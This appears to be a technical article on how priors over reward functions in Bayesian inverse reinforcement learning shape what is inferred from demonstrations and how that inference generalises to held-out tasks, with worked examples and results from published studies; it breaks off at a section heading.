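# Priors over reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning and how they affect generalisation to held-out tasks

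## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why the data alone do not settle it

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from how it behaves. The agent may be a driver, an animal or a pilot. A program receives a record of what the agent did and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each state and action, according to how good it is for the agent. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications such as predicting taxi routes and teaching a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flying. Engineers often prefer a reward to a plain copy of the behaviour because a reward can still guide action after circumstances change.

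Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, yet they can imply quite different actions in situations nobody has recorded. The learner therefore needs something beyond the data to choose among them. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, this is the prior, the weight the learner gives each reward function before it sees any demonstration of the task at hand.

### The decision process and its inverse

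Nearly all of this work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a rule for where the agent starts, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

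*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) uses a small example with five states in a row. One action moves the agent a step to the right with probability 0.6 and a step to the left with probability 0.4. The other action always sends it to the leftmost state. The rightmost state has reward 1, the leftmost has reward 0.1, and the three between them have reward 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

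A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, and an optimal policy makes the expected return as large as possible. In the five-state row the optimal policy is to try to move right everywhere, in spite of the small reward at the left end. One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on:

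$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that maximises it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. It treats the case where the learner knows the agent's entire policy, and the more realistic case where the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the agent's states and actions. In Arora and Doshi's formal definition, the learner receives the demonstrations and the decision process without its reward, and must determine the reward that "best explains" the demonstrations. Applying this definition requires specifying how a reward produces behaviour and what to do when several rewards explain the behaviour equally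 well.

### Three models of how a reward produces behaviour

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent is exactly optimal, so in every state it takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. Under this assumption, a single mistake by a human demonstrator rules out the true reward, because an optimal agent with that reward would never have made it.

The Boltzmann model allows slips and makes the costly ones rare. The probability of an action grows with the exponential of its optimal Q-value:

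$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent chooses the better action. Suppose two actions differ by 1 in $Q^*$. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses each with equal probability, at $\beta = 1$ it chooses the better one 73% of the time, and at $\beta = 5$ more than 99% of the time. Only differences within a state matter, so raising both Q-values by the same amount does not change the probabilities.

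The remaining standard model, maximum causal entropy, grew out of *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). The agent maximises its return plus a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its own choices. The solution is again an exponential rule, but with a "soft" Q-value in place of $Q^*$, computed by replacing the maximum over next actions in the equation above with a smoothed maximum, $\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s',a')/\alpha)$. The Boltzmann rule values an action as though the agent would act optimally from the next step on, whereas the soft Q-value takes the later randomness into account. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a traveller who can take a direct train or a route with connections that is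 slightly faster if every connection works. An optimal agent may take the connections, but someone prone to mistakes may sensibly take the direct train. Economists derive the same formulas from discrete-choice models, in which, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains, the agent chooses rationally but each action carries a random extra payoff that the observer cannot see.

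None of the three behaviour models describes people accurately. For example, people tend not to discount the future at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a serious problem, but it is separate from the ambiguity that makes the prior matter, which remains even when the behaviour model is exactly right.

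### Bayes' formula for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the learner should not return one reward function at all but a probability distribution over them. Write $D$ for the demonstrations. Then

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\; P(R)}{P(D)} .$$

$P(R)$ is the prior. The likelihood, $P(D \mid R)$, is the probability that an agent with reward $R$ would have acted as the demonstrations show. The denominator, $P(D)$, is the same for every reward and only normalises the posterior. $P(R \mid D)$ is the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how well each reward function predicts the demonstrations. Many methods then reduce the posterior to a single reward, either the one with the highest posterior density (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) or the average of all rewards weighted by the posterior (the posterior mean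 reward).

For the likelihood Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann model. They assume that the agent's policy does not change over time, so that the probabilities of the separate choices simply multiply, and Choi and Kim write the product out in full:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a_i;R))}{\sum_{a} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a;R))} .$$

The sum in the denominator depends on $R$, so it cannot be dropped. Without it, adding a positive constant to every reward would raise the likelihood even though the predicted behaviour stayed the same.

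In most of statistics a prior is a temporary help. It softens the effect of a small dataset, as Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, put it, and one expects it to fade as data accumulate. To see why it need not fade here, compare two reward functions:

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \cdot \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} .$$

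If $R_1$ and $R_2$ produce the same policy, their likelihoods are equal however many demonstrations the learner sees, so its relative preference between them stays as the prior set it. The prior gives no weight to reward functions outside its support, so their posterior weight is also zero, regardless of the demonstrations.

### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every reward function that is consistent with the observed behaviour under the assumed behaviour model. If that model is exact optimality and the policy $\pi$ is fully known, a reward function belongs to the set if and only if $Q^\pi(s,a) \le V^\pi(s)$ for every state and action. Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of following $\pi$ from $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking $a$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards, so the condition means that no single departure from the policy increases the expected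 return. With the policy fixed, both sides are linear in the reward, which makes the condition a set of linear inequalities. Choi and Kim call the region they define the reward optimality region. As Oh derives in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the immediate reward cancels if the reward depends on the state alone, because it is then the same for every action. The inequalities then compare only the expected values of the states that the actions lead to.

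This region always contains more than one reward. It includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward gives every policy the same return and so makes every policy optimal. Multiplying any reward in the region by a positive constant also gives a reward in the region, because this scales all returns by the same factor and preserves their order.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ into

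$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs because the discounted potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the starting state $s_0$ is fixed before the agent acts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which $\Phi$ is constant.

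Exact optimality allows even more reward functions than these three operations suggest, because it constrains only which policy is best, not how the others rank. For example, the feasible set includes a reward function that assigns the same positive reward to the observed action in each state and zero to every other action.

Noisy behaviour is more informative than optimal behaviour because the frequency of each mistake indicates how much reward the agent would lose by making it. An agent with zero reward would act at random under either noisy model, so purposeful behaviour rules out the zero reward. Noisy behaviour also determines the scale of the reward if the learner knows $\beta$ (or $\alpha$). Otherwise, the learner cannot distinguish an agent with large rewards and noisy choices from one with small rewards and less noisy choices. The ambiguity from shaping remains even then, because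 shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged under the exponential rule.

For the maximum causal entropy model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the feasible set completely. Take the observed policy $\pi$ and choose any function $v$ of the state whatever. Then

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

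is a feasible reward, and there are no others. A count of unknowns makes the result plausible. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function of state and action consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, and so $n$ numbers remain free. In the five-state row that is ten unknowns, five facts and five free choices, even for an observer who knows the policy perfectly.

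Setting $v$ to zero gives a reward equal to $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the agent's action. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* starts from this trivial solution and then picks one member of the feasible set by an explicit convention, for example that a "do nothing" action has reward zero. Other methods get a unique answer by allowing only certain forms of reward, which in Bayesian terms is also a prior, one that gives zero probability to all other forms.

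The reward functions in a feasible set can represent different goals, as an example by Ramachandran and Amir shows. An agent in a four-state process keeps returning to a state $s_1$, where its preferred action leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. The agent may value $s_1$ itself, or it may value $s_2$ or $s_3$ and return to $s_1$ because that is the way there. These goals would call for different behaviour if the passage from $s_1$ to $s_2$ were closed.

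### Two kinds of held-out task, two kinds of exclusion

According to Skalse and Abate, the ambiguity does no harm under any of the three behaviour models as long as the learner stays in the environment where the demonstrations were given. Their guarantee no longer holds when the reward is used in a new environment. Researchers therefore test learners on held-out tasks, which are used only for testing and differ in some way from the training tasks. The term "held-out tasks" covers two quite different experiments.

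In one kind of held-out task, the agent's reward stays the same but its environment changes. For example, a wall moves, the floor becomes slippery, or the agent starts somewhere else. The learner must use its posterior from the old environment to act in the new one. This can fail when the posterior is still spread over rewards that imply the same behaviour in the old environment but different behaviour in the new one. For instance, the reward for a transition that could not occur in the old environment had no influence on behaviour there, so the learner's estimate of it can come only from the prior.

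In the other experiment, the reward is new. The learner trains on many tasks whose reward functions are drawn from a common distribution, then receives a few demonstrations of a task with a reward it has not met. It carries over a prior shaped by the earlier tasks rather than an inferred reward, and the risk is that this prior gives the new reward too little weight. Good results with a moved wall are therefore weak evidence of good performance on new rewards, and vice versa. The usual score in both experiments is the expected value difference, which is the true return lost by acting optimally for the inferred reward instead of the true one.

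Behaviour that an experimenter deliberately leaves out of training causes similar confusion. Suppose an experimenter cuts motorway overtaking from a single driver's demonstrations, which changes $D$ in Bayes' formula. If the cut removes whole stretches of road, the likelihood has no factors for the choices she made there, and the learner has to rely on the prior instead. But if the cut removes only the moments when she pulled out and keeps those when she stayed behind a lorry, the learner treats the missing manoeuvres as ones she chose not to make. It then wrongly infers, with growing confidence, that she dislikes overtaking.

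The experimenter might instead keep every driver's record whole but drop all drivers who are in a hurry from the training set. This leaves each likelihood intact but distorts $P(R)$, since a prior learned from unhurried drivers may give the rewards of hurried ones very little weight. Enough demonstrations from a hurried driver can still correct the learner, unless the prior gives those rewards no weight at all.

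## Priors chosen by hand and what each one infers

The most direct way to get a prior is to write down a formula. A problem with only two unknown numbers is enough to show how differently the common formulas behave.

### A coin behind a blue door

In the training house a corridor leads to one room, behind a blue door, and the room always contains a coin. The agent either enters the room or stays in the corridor, which has reward 0. The reward for being in a room is

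$$R = w_1\,[\text{coin}] + w_2\,[\text{blue door}],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the room has that feature and 0 if not. Each demonstration is a single choice, so discounting plays no part. Suppose the agent follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and enters the room 88% of the time. Then $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, because a difference of 2 in reward produces that frequency. More demonstrations would pin down the sum more precisely and leave the split between the two weights as uncertain as before. An agent that cares only about coins, (2, 0), behaves just like one that cares only about blue doors, (0, 2), or one that dislikes blue doors but likes coins enough to put up with them, (3, −1).

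A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives each weight the density

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\, e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Under the Gaussian prior, the log of the joint density is $-(w_1^2 + w_2^2)/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so the MAP estimate is the point on the line closest to the origin, (1, 1), which gives the two features equal weight.

A Laplace prior has the density

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{2b}\, e^{-|w|/b},$$

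and its logarithm penalises the sum of absolute values, $|w_1| + |w_2|$. Everywhere on the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2) that sum is 2, so the Laplace prior gives all these points the same density and there is no single MAP estimate. The tie breaks as soon as the two weights have different scales. The penalty $w_1/b_1 + w_2/b_2$ then changes steadily along the segment, so its minimum lies at one end, and the whole reward goes to the feature with the larger scale. With $b_1 = 1.1$ and $b_2 = 1$ the MAP estimate jumps to (2, 0), although the density there is only 1.2 times the density at (0, 2). The same 10% difference in the widths of a Gaussian prior moves its estimate only to about (1.10, 0.90).

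The held-out house has two rooms, and the coin is now behind a red door. No demonstration involved a red door, so a prior centred on zero leaves the estimated weight of the red-door feature at 0. The learner therefore assigns a value of $w_1$ to the red room and $w_2$ to the blue room.

| Prior on the two weights | MAP estimate (coin, blue door) | Where the learner goes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal widths | (1, 1) | either door, a tie |
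| Gaussian, coin 10% wider | (1.10, 0.90) | red door, for the coin |
| Laplace, equal scales | any point from (2, 0) to (0, 2) | depends on the point the optimiser happens to return |
| Laplace, coin 10% wider | (2, 0) | red door, for the coin |
| Laplace, blue door 10% wider | (0, 2) | blue door, leaving the coin |

Every row uses the same demonstrations. If the agent wanted the coin, a learner that goes to the blue door loses the entire return of 2. A programmer can also shift the inference by accident, since recording the coin feature as 1.1 instead of 1 has the same effect as widening its prior by 10%.

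Choosing the demonstrations more carefully would not help either, because in the training house the coin is behind the blue door wherever the agent starts. This applies even to the method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which can select the starting state of the next demonstration to reduce posterior uncertainty as much as possible.

### Priors that treat each state separately

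Ramachandran and Amir proposed several priors for different kinds of problem. When nothing else is known, they assume the rewards of different states are independent and identically distributed. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the fewest assumptions.

For a learner with no information at all they suggest the uniform prior, which gives every reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ the same density:

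$$P(R(s)=r) = \frac{1}{2R_{\max}}, \qquad -R_{\max} \le r \le R_{\max}.$$

To avoid setting a bound, one can use $P(R) = 1$ for all rewards, which is "improper" because its integral is not finite. In the coin example, a uniform prior on the weights with a bound of 3 is flat from (−1, 3) to (3, −1), so a quarter of the posterior probability falls on rewards that penalise the coin. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that a prior that is flat over rewards also gives different weights to different policies.

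Some researchers use a flat prior with exceptions. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) assigns zero probability to equal terrain weights and the same probability to every other set of weights. Equal weights would explain any demonstration, because every demonstration would look Boltzmann-optimal under them.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the Gaussian and Laplace priors for problems in which most states have negligible reward. The coin example shows that the Laplace prior suits these problems better, because its MAP estimate often makes rewards exactly zero, while a Gaussian prior shrinks every reward but rarely makes one exactly zero. The Laplace prior corresponds to the penalty in Ng and Russell's original algorithm. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty encourages a reward that is non-zero in only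 a few states.

The Gaussian has remained popular partly because it is convenient. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) chooses it because it represents uncertainty around a nominal reward simply and keeps inference tractable. The nominal reward need not be zero. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) centres the prior on a reward specified in advance and uses the variance to set how far the expert's demonstrations can move the estimate. Their effect on the estimate vanishes as the variance goes to zero.

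Choi and Kim used the mean of a Gaussian prior to express partial knowledge of a driver in a simulated car race. They assumed that the driver was heading for a goal, but assumed nothing about the driver's preferences about speed or the track. They therefore set the prior mean to 1 for the goal weight and 0 for the other four weights, each with variance 1. One driver's true weights were 1 for the goal, 0.1 for high speed and 0 for everything else. From five demonstrations at a time, the MAP estimates were 1.00 for the goal, matching its prior mean, but 0.29 for high speed and −0.19 for leaving the track. A car using the estimated weights took about 25 steps to reach the goal, compared with the driver's 20.

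With a Gaussian prior and an exactly optimal agent, finding the MAP estimate is a geometric problem. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, give the likelihood the value 1 if all observed actions are optimal and 0 otherwise. The MAP estimate then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(R-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(R-\mu)$$

over the feasible set, where $\mu$ is the prior mean and $\Sigma$ the prior covariance. In other words, it is the feasible reward closest to the prior mean, with distances measured by the covariance. Since the feasible set is an intersection of linear inequalities, this is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. There is a catch, however. If $\mu$ is zero, the closest feasible reward is the zero reward itself, because under exact optimality it explains every policy. A zero-centred Gaussian therefore needs noisy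 behaviour, as in the coin example, or an additional constraint before it yields anything at all.

For planning problems, where most states have low reward and a few goal states have high reward, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta prior for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$:

$$P(R(s)=r) \propto \left(\frac{r}{R_{\max}}\right)^{-1/2}\left(1-\frac{r}{R_{\max}}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The prior's density is lowest in the middle of the range and rises towards both ends. In the coin example, with a maximum of 2, the two ends of the segment get more density than (1, 1). The prior therefore favours a single explanation, but it doesn't favour the coin over the door or the door over the coin.

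*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) replaced an earlier product of Beta priors with a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards are non-negative and sum to one. Fixing the sum separates the reward from the parameter for how reliably the agent chooses. With two features, the Dirichlet prior allows, up to scale, all the points on the segment between the two pure explanations and only those, so it rules out (3, −1) before any data arrive. The robot navigation study also uses a Dirichlet prior when the preferred terrain is already known, and gives that terrain a larger parameter.

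### Priors that tie states together

Treating the rewards of different states as independent ignores useful knowledge when similar states are likely to have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A state lists the agent's position and the values of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has the key. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one entry. Neighbouring states should tend to have similar rewards because many of these facts make no difference at a given moment. For example, once the agent is picking up the treasure chest, it hardly matters whether the door is locked.

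To express this they borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets:

$$P(R) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')} R(s)R(s') - H\sum_s R(s)\Big).$$

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, $J$ sets the strength of the coupling, $H$ shifts all rewards up or down, and $Z$ normalises the prior. With the signs as Ramachandran and Amir print them, $J$ must be negative for the prior to favour neighbours with matching rewards. If $J = -1$ and $H = 0$, a neighbouring pair with rewards 1 and 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a pair with rewards 1 and −1.

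They generated dungeons of various sizes from a database of common-sense knowledge and compared three priors. The Ising prior gave rewards significantly closer to the true ones than the uniform or Gaussian prior did. This is evidence that a suitable prior can help, but they designed both the games and the prior around the idea of neighbouring states. They also measured the distance between rewards, not the quality of the resulting behaviour, and left open how well an inferred reward would work if the transition function changed. Their main experiment provides little evidence about the choice of prior, because they used only a uniform prior, on problems with rewards drawn from a Gaussian, and compared the result with Ng and Russell's algorithm.

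A Gaussian prior can also tie states together. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), which concerns agents that must act on a new reward without further training, contrasts a "white noise" prior, where every state is independent, with one of the form

$$P(R) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R(s)-R(s'))^2\big] - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s)^2\big]\Big).$$

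The first expectation is over pairs of related states, so the prior directly penalises differences in their rewards. The second keeps the overall reward level near zero, with a strength set by $\alpha$.

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, let the features of a state determine which states count as similar. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A function called the kernel supplies the covariances. Theirs, before a small correction for numerical stability, is

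$$k(x_i,x_j) = v\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \Lambda_k\,(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2\Big),$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ in state $i$, $v$ is the overall variance, and $\Lambda_k$ says how much feature $k$ matters. States that agree on all the features with large $\Lambda_k$ must have similar rewards, however much they differ in the others.

The algorithm looks for the rewards $u$ at a set of reference states, together with the kernel parameters, that best combine a high prior density with a good fit to the demonstrations. For the fit it uses the maximum causal entropy model. It then computes the most likely reward at any new state from

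$$R_* = K_{*u}\,K_{uu}^{-1}\,u,$$

where $K_{*u}$ holds the covariances between the new state and the reference states, and $K_{uu}$ those among the reference states. Far from every reference state the covariances vanish and the reward returns to zero.

In the coin example, we can use the blue room, with its coin and reward of 2, as the only reference state and have the second feature record whether the door is blue. The formula then gives a reward of $2e^{-\Lambda_{\text{door}}/2}$ to a room with a coin and a door of another colour, and $2e^{-\Lambda_{\text{coin}}/2}$ to an empty blue room. If both parameters are 1, each room gets about 1.2. If $\Lambda_{\text{coin}}$ is 4 and $\Lambda_{\text{door}}$ is 0.1, the room with the coin gets 1.9 and the empty blue room gets 0.27. The kernel therefore extends the reward to the new house, and its parameters determine how much each room gets.

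Levine and colleagues learn these parameters from the demonstrations, but in the training house the coin and the blue door always occur together, so the fit depends only on the sum $\Lambda_{\text{coin}} + \Lambda_{\text{door}}$. They also add a penalty, $\sum_k \log(\Lambda_k + 1)$, to favour kernels with few relevant features. For a given sum, this penalty is smallest when one of the two parameters is zero. The learner would therefore drop either the coin or the door, and the penalty is the same either way.

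Their experiments gave the features more chance to vary separately. In the "objectworld", a 32 × 32 grid with randomly placed coloured objects, the true reward was positive in cells that were both within three cells of one colour and within two cells of another, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. Other colours did not affect the reward. The team learned a reward in one grid and tested it in four new grids with the objects rearranged. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian-process reward led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. Maximum entropy with a reward linear in the features did worse. A Laplace prior on its weights helped, but the results were still worse than with the Gaussian process.

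In a driving simulator, the demonstrator drove as fast as possible but never at more than double the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With discrete features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than the older methods on the training road, but much better on new roads. The older methods had found rewards that fitted the demonstrations without depending on the right features. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks on which linear rewards would do poorly, and they expect the Gaussian process to have no great advantage where good features are already supplied. The Gaussian process also both allows non-linear rewards and learns which features matter, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the better results on new roads.

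### Penalties as priors

Many algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning never mention a prior. They maximise a score for how well a reward fits the behaviour, often minus a penalty on the reward. Taking logarithms in Bayes' formula shows the connection:

$$R_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_R\,\big[\log P(D \mid R) + \log P(R)\big].$$

Up to sign and an additive constant, a penalty on the sum of squared reward weights is the logarithm of a Gaussian prior, and a penalty on the sum of their absolute values is the logarithm of a Laplace prior. A heavier penalty means a narrower prior. Choosing a penalty, usually called regularisation, therefore amounts to choosing a prior and has the same consequences for held-out tasks.

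Choi and Kim made this into a general description. They allow any likelihood of the form $P(D \mid R) \propto \exp(\beta f(D;R))$, where $f$ is the score an algorithm uses, and prove that five earlier algorithms compute MAP estimates. In maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that makes the expert's policy better than the alternatives by a clear margin, the prior is Gaussian. For the other four it is uniform:

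- Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories compares the expert's return with the best possible return.
- Policy matching penalises squared differences between the observed and predicted probabilities of actions.
- A game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire looks at the feature on which the learner does worst relative to the expert.
- Maximum entropy uses the log-probability of the demonstrations.

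Ramachandran and Amir had already proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known optimal policy is a MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. The two results do not conflict, because they concern different algorithms. The equivalence is limited, however, because a score such as a difference in returns is not the probability that some agent would behave as observed. The score may give the same best reward as a Bayesian calculation, but it does not support a claim that one reward is three times as probable as another.

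Choi and Kim also measured how much the correct prior helps. They divided gridworlds into regions, drew a weight for each region from a Gaussian distribution, and gave the learner ten demonstrations of 50 steps. They computed MAP estimates with the same Boltzmann likelihood under two priors, a uniform one and the Gaussian that had generated the weights. In all six settings they tried, the correct prior brought the estimated weights closer to the true ones, and it reduced the return lost in every setting except the one with 36 regions. There, the distance to the true weights fell from 4.45 to 0.83, but the loss rose slightly, from 0.13 to 0.16. With 64 regions the loss fell from 1.63 to 0.41. With 1,024 regions the distance fell from 18.21 to 3.17 and the loss from 2.17 to 0.87. Closeness to the true weights is still a poor guide to behaviour. With 36 regions, maximum margin planning came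 within 0.85 of them but lost 10.74 in return. All these figures come from the training environment, and outside an experiment the learner is not given the distribution that produced the reward.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues the practice of choosing among equally good rewards by simplicity, using sparsity and low rank as priors. Low rank means that a few underlying patterns generate the whole table of rewards.

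### Two recent choices

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study groups in which each agent's reward combines its own intrinsic reward with those of the others, weighted by its altruism. They place independent zero-mean Gaussian priors on the intrinsic rewards so that states with little information about them carry no intrinsic reward. They consider this safer than assuming incentives in states nobody can reach. They use a uniform prior for altruism because they want to explore the whole range from spiteful to generous.

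Their program applies the Gaussian to a parameter $\psi$, which a sigmoid converts into a reward between 0 and 1, so $\psi = 0$ gives a reward of 0.5. This does not undermine their reasoning, because giving every state 0.5 motivates an agent no more than giving every state 0.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also varied the width of the Gaussian, in random games with three players and 343 states. Inference was worse when the prior was too narrow or too wide, and with a nearly uniform prior the estimates of intrinsic reward were no better than random guesses. A very wide prior is therefore not necessarily the cautious option, though the cause of the poor estimates is uncertain. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that a Gaussian prior also helps their sampling algorithm converge, so a wide prior may have failed partly because the algorithm did not converge. The sigmoid also turns a very wide Gaussian on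 $\psi$ into a prior concentrated near rewards of 0 and 1, which is far from uniform.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) deals with rewards that depend on the history as well as the current state. For instance, an agent may earn a reward at the office only if it has fetched coffee first. The learner represents such a reward as a small machine that changes its internal state as events occur and gives rewards accordingly. The team began with a uniform prior over machines but found it useful to favour simple ones, in which most events neither change the internal state nor give a reward.

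Suppose a machine has $n$ internal states, $m$ possible events and $G$ possible reward values. Of its $nm$ transitions, $i$ pay zero and $j$ leave the internal state as it was. Its prior weight, up to normalisation, is

$$p_r^{\,i}\left(\frac{1-p_r}{G-1}\right)^{nm-i} p_t^{\,j}\left(\frac{1-p_t}{n-1}\right)^{nm-j},$$

with $p_r = 3/4$ and $p_t = 3/5$ in the experiments. For a machine with three internal states and two reward values, each additional payment divides the prior weight by 3, and so does each additional change of internal state.

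Topper and colleagues tested the method on three gridworlds, and the learner matched or beat the noisy expert in each. In the coffee task it earned 0.68 per episode, compared with the expert's 0.55. They report no such comparison between the two priors, so the evidence that the simpler one helps comes from their early trials. Their setting for the expert's reliability made differences in likelihood so extreme that the prior hardly counted, so they raised the likelihood to the power $1/T$ and left the prior unchanged. In the coffee task $T$ never fell below 300, so 10,000 recorded actions had no more weight relative to the prior than about 33 would have in Bayes' formula.

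## Why uniform and simple priors are not neutral

Giving every reward function the same weight favours some conclusions about what an agent wants before any demonstration is observed, and so does favouring the simplest reward function that fits. A programmer who knows nothing about what the agent wants may choose either approach because it seems neutral.

### Uniform over what?

Suppose we want to infer how a traveller trades money against time, and we assume only that an hour is worth between £10 and £30 to her. We can write her reward for a trip as $-\text{fare} - v \cdot \text{hours}$ and make $v$ uniform between 10 and 30. The probability that she values an hour at more than £20 is then 1/2. We could instead write the reward as $-u \cdot \text{fare} - \text{minutes}$, where $u$ is the number of minutes she would give up to save a pound. The same range of preferences now runs from $u =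 2$ to $u = 6$, and she values an hour at more than £20 when $u$ is below 3. If we make $u$ uniform, the probability of that is only 1/4.

In general, a change of variable multiplies the density by the rate at which one description changes with the other:

$$p_u(u) = p_v(v(u))\,\left|\frac{dv}{du}\right|.$$

Since $v = 60/u$, a uniform prior on $v$ makes the density of $u$ nine times as high at $u = 2$ as at $u = 6$. Whether a prior over rewards is uniform therefore depends on which parameters describe the reward.

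A prior that is uniform over rewards is generally not uniform over policies, so looking at the agent's policy, which is the same in either description, does not avoid the problem. Suppose an agent in state A can stay there, with reward $x$ at each step, or leave by either of two actions, with rewards $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both actions lead to state B, where the agent remains permanently and receives $z$ at every step. The four rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is exactly optimal.

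Staying forever has return $x + 0.9x + 0.81x + \dots = 10x$. Leaving by action $i$ has return $y_i + 9z$, and an agent that leaves will choose the larger of $y_1$ and $y_2$, which we can call $m$. Staying is therefore optimal when $10x \ge m + 9z$, or

$$x \ge 0.1\,m + 0.9\,z.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it lies in that range too. For any such number $t$, the probability that $x \ge t$ is $(1-t)/2$. It remains to average over $m$ and $z$. The mean of $z$ is 0, and the mean of the larger of two independent uniform draws from this range is 1/3, which gives

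$$P(\text{stay}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.9 \cdot 0\right) = \tfrac{29}{60} \approx 0.48.$$

The two leaving actions split the remaining 31/60 equally, so each is optimal with probability 31/120, or about 0.26. If all three actions were equally likely to be optimal, each would have probability 1/3.

This happens because both leaving actions lead to the same future. The optimal choice depends mostly on whether $x$ or $z$ is larger. Each is larger about half the time, and the leaving actions split their half between them. With 99 leaving actions instead of two, staying would still be optimal 45% of the time. If the demonstrations never pass through A, the learner will use these same probabilities to predict what the agent does there.

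### The bias comes from the environment

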